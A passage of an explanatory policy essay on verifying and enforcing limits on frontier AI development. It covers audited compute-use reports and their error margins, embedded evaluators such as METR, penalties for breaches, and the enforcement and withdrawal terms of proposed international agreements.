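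The company would sort the jobs into the categories described earlier and publish a report of the totals that explains its method and estimates the error. An outside auditor would verify the report, which would also list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these reports where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial filings or a dedicated law. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to avoid signing something false by accident.

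The scheme's main weaknesses are unlogged compute, mislabeled work, and employees who deceive their managers. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version is not strong enough to verify a slowdown, since a company under a strict limit would have much more reason to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under such a limit. That figure is a forecast for a proposed scheme, and they are not very confident in any of the scheme's details.

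How much 6% matters depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company may use 15% of its compute for capabilities research. If it hides additional capabilities research equal to 6% of its total compute, the true share is 21%, well over the limit. If the hidden amount is only 6% of its declared capabilities research, the true share is just under 16%. Both are far below the 64% in the sample report that Larsen and Dean use as a starting point. An audit with errors of this size could confirm a big slowdown but would be poor evidence that two rivals had slowed equally.

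### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors will understand a company's records better if they can also talk to its staff. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would have embedded evaluators with employee-like access. They would report incidents, help assess both finished models and the training process, and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

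Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of a suitable evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Redactions do less harm if evaluators explain how the missing material affected their conclusions. In the pilot report, the evaluators stated that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to their conclusions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic report, the reviewers read five passages that the public could not see and tried to mark the conclusions that depended on such evidence. Readers who cannot see the evidence still have to trust METR, but they don't have to rely only on the company.

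Embedded evaluators would be in a much better position than the people He Jiankui confided in, who had nowhere to report his plans, because an evaluator's job includes reporting incidents. They would also see more than the whaling commission's scientists, who mostly reviewed plans and results that the Japanese government chose to submit. But they would share those scientists' main weakness, a lack of power to stop the work. The scientists could criticise a permit but not refuse it, and Amodei's list of the evaluators' duties does not include stopping a training run.

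The comparison with banks makes embedded evaluators seem more secure than they are. A bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is unilateral, and the company has already withdrawn a similar promise, its 2023 commitment to pause, when keeping it would have put the company at a competitive disadvantage. If a company expelled its evaluators, everyone would notice, which gives it some reason not to. Amodei's proposed legislation would remove the choice by making embedded evaluators compulsory.

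Evaluators may also depend on developers for money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of AI model output, and that OpenAI paid for it. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but few nonprofits could afford such an investigation if the company declined to pay. A levy on all frontier developers could fund the work without letting any one of them decide whether it happens. Someone may also need to check the evaluators' competence and independence. California's legislature has passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

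### Responding to a breach

Detection deters cheating only if getting caught has consequences. Suppose a company expects to gain $1 billion from a forbidden training run and has a one in four chance of being caught. If it keeps the gain either way, the fine has to exceed $4 billion for the company to expect a loss from cheating. If regulators also delete the model when they catch the company, wiping out the gain, a fine of just over $3 billion is enough. The required fine grows quickly as detection gets worse, and for research on eight hidden chips no realistic fine would be large enough. Prison sentences and the disapproval of colleagues might deter such research more effectively, since they affect the individual researchers a secret project needs.

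Small breaches should have small consequences, or inspectors will hesitate to report them. A company that files a late or careless compute report might face more frequent audits, and one that lies in a report might lose some of its chips. Without intermediate penalties, a regulator has to choose between sending a warning letter and closing a company that thousands of customers depend on, and will usually send the letter.

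Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of a violation by another would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that did not settle the matter, the Executive Council could order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises members to sabotage a dangerous project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. A country that did so would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop.

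This works better against a small country than against the two leading ones. The council decides by consensus, so it could not easily find the United States or China in violation without that country's consent. However, the draft lets any member use force on "credible evidence" without the council's prior approval, and the council reviews the decision afterwards. Between the two powers, enforcement would therefore depend on each side's own intelligence and readiness to act on it. This is frightening because a secret AI project can be hidden in an ordinary-looking building. Scher and colleagues reply that states would act in self-defence whatever a treaty said, and that written rules might at least restrain them. They may be right, but a false alarm could start a war, so accurate verification becomes even more important.

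### Leaving the agreement

A country can also leave an agreement lawfully, as Japan left the whaling commission. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, examined the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of the treaties named specific conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly deal with a member that wants to leave early, usually because "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

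North Korea used a withdrawal clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal, but neither their objections nor United Nations sanctions stopped the programme. The United States lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build the defences that the treaty restricted. A right to withdraw makes governments more willing to join a treaty, but they may use it to resume the activity that the treaty restricts.

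The 2026 paper and the draft treaty strike this balance differently.

| Term | *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Notice of withdrawal | Four months | Twelve months |
| Duties of a country that leaves | None specified | Give up or disable its large AI clusters |
| After it has left | Nothing specified | Other members may still use force against dangerous projects |

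The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. The paper would drop the right to withdraw altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The draft treaty's longer notice period protects the countries that stay, giving them a year to remove the leaver's chips or prepare for it to resume developing frontier AI.

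But a country that leaves in order to build more powerful AI is the least likely to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that their draft does not adopt, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These would make the exit terms enforceable, but they would also let each government cripple a large part of the other's economy in an unrelated dispute, so neither is likely to accept them soon. Without such switches, the 2026 paper assumes, a great power would comply mainly to avoid damaging its reputation.

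A fixed term creates a different problem, because companies that expect the limits to expire can spend the final years preparing to race. Under the paper's terms, a new organisation would use the five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits safely. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country that wanted the pause to end could therefore refuse every proposal and wait. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, continued unless three quarters of the members voted to lift it. The paper suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the next phase without the rest, so that a minor member could not hold up the others. A member that lost such a vote could still withdraw on four months' notice.
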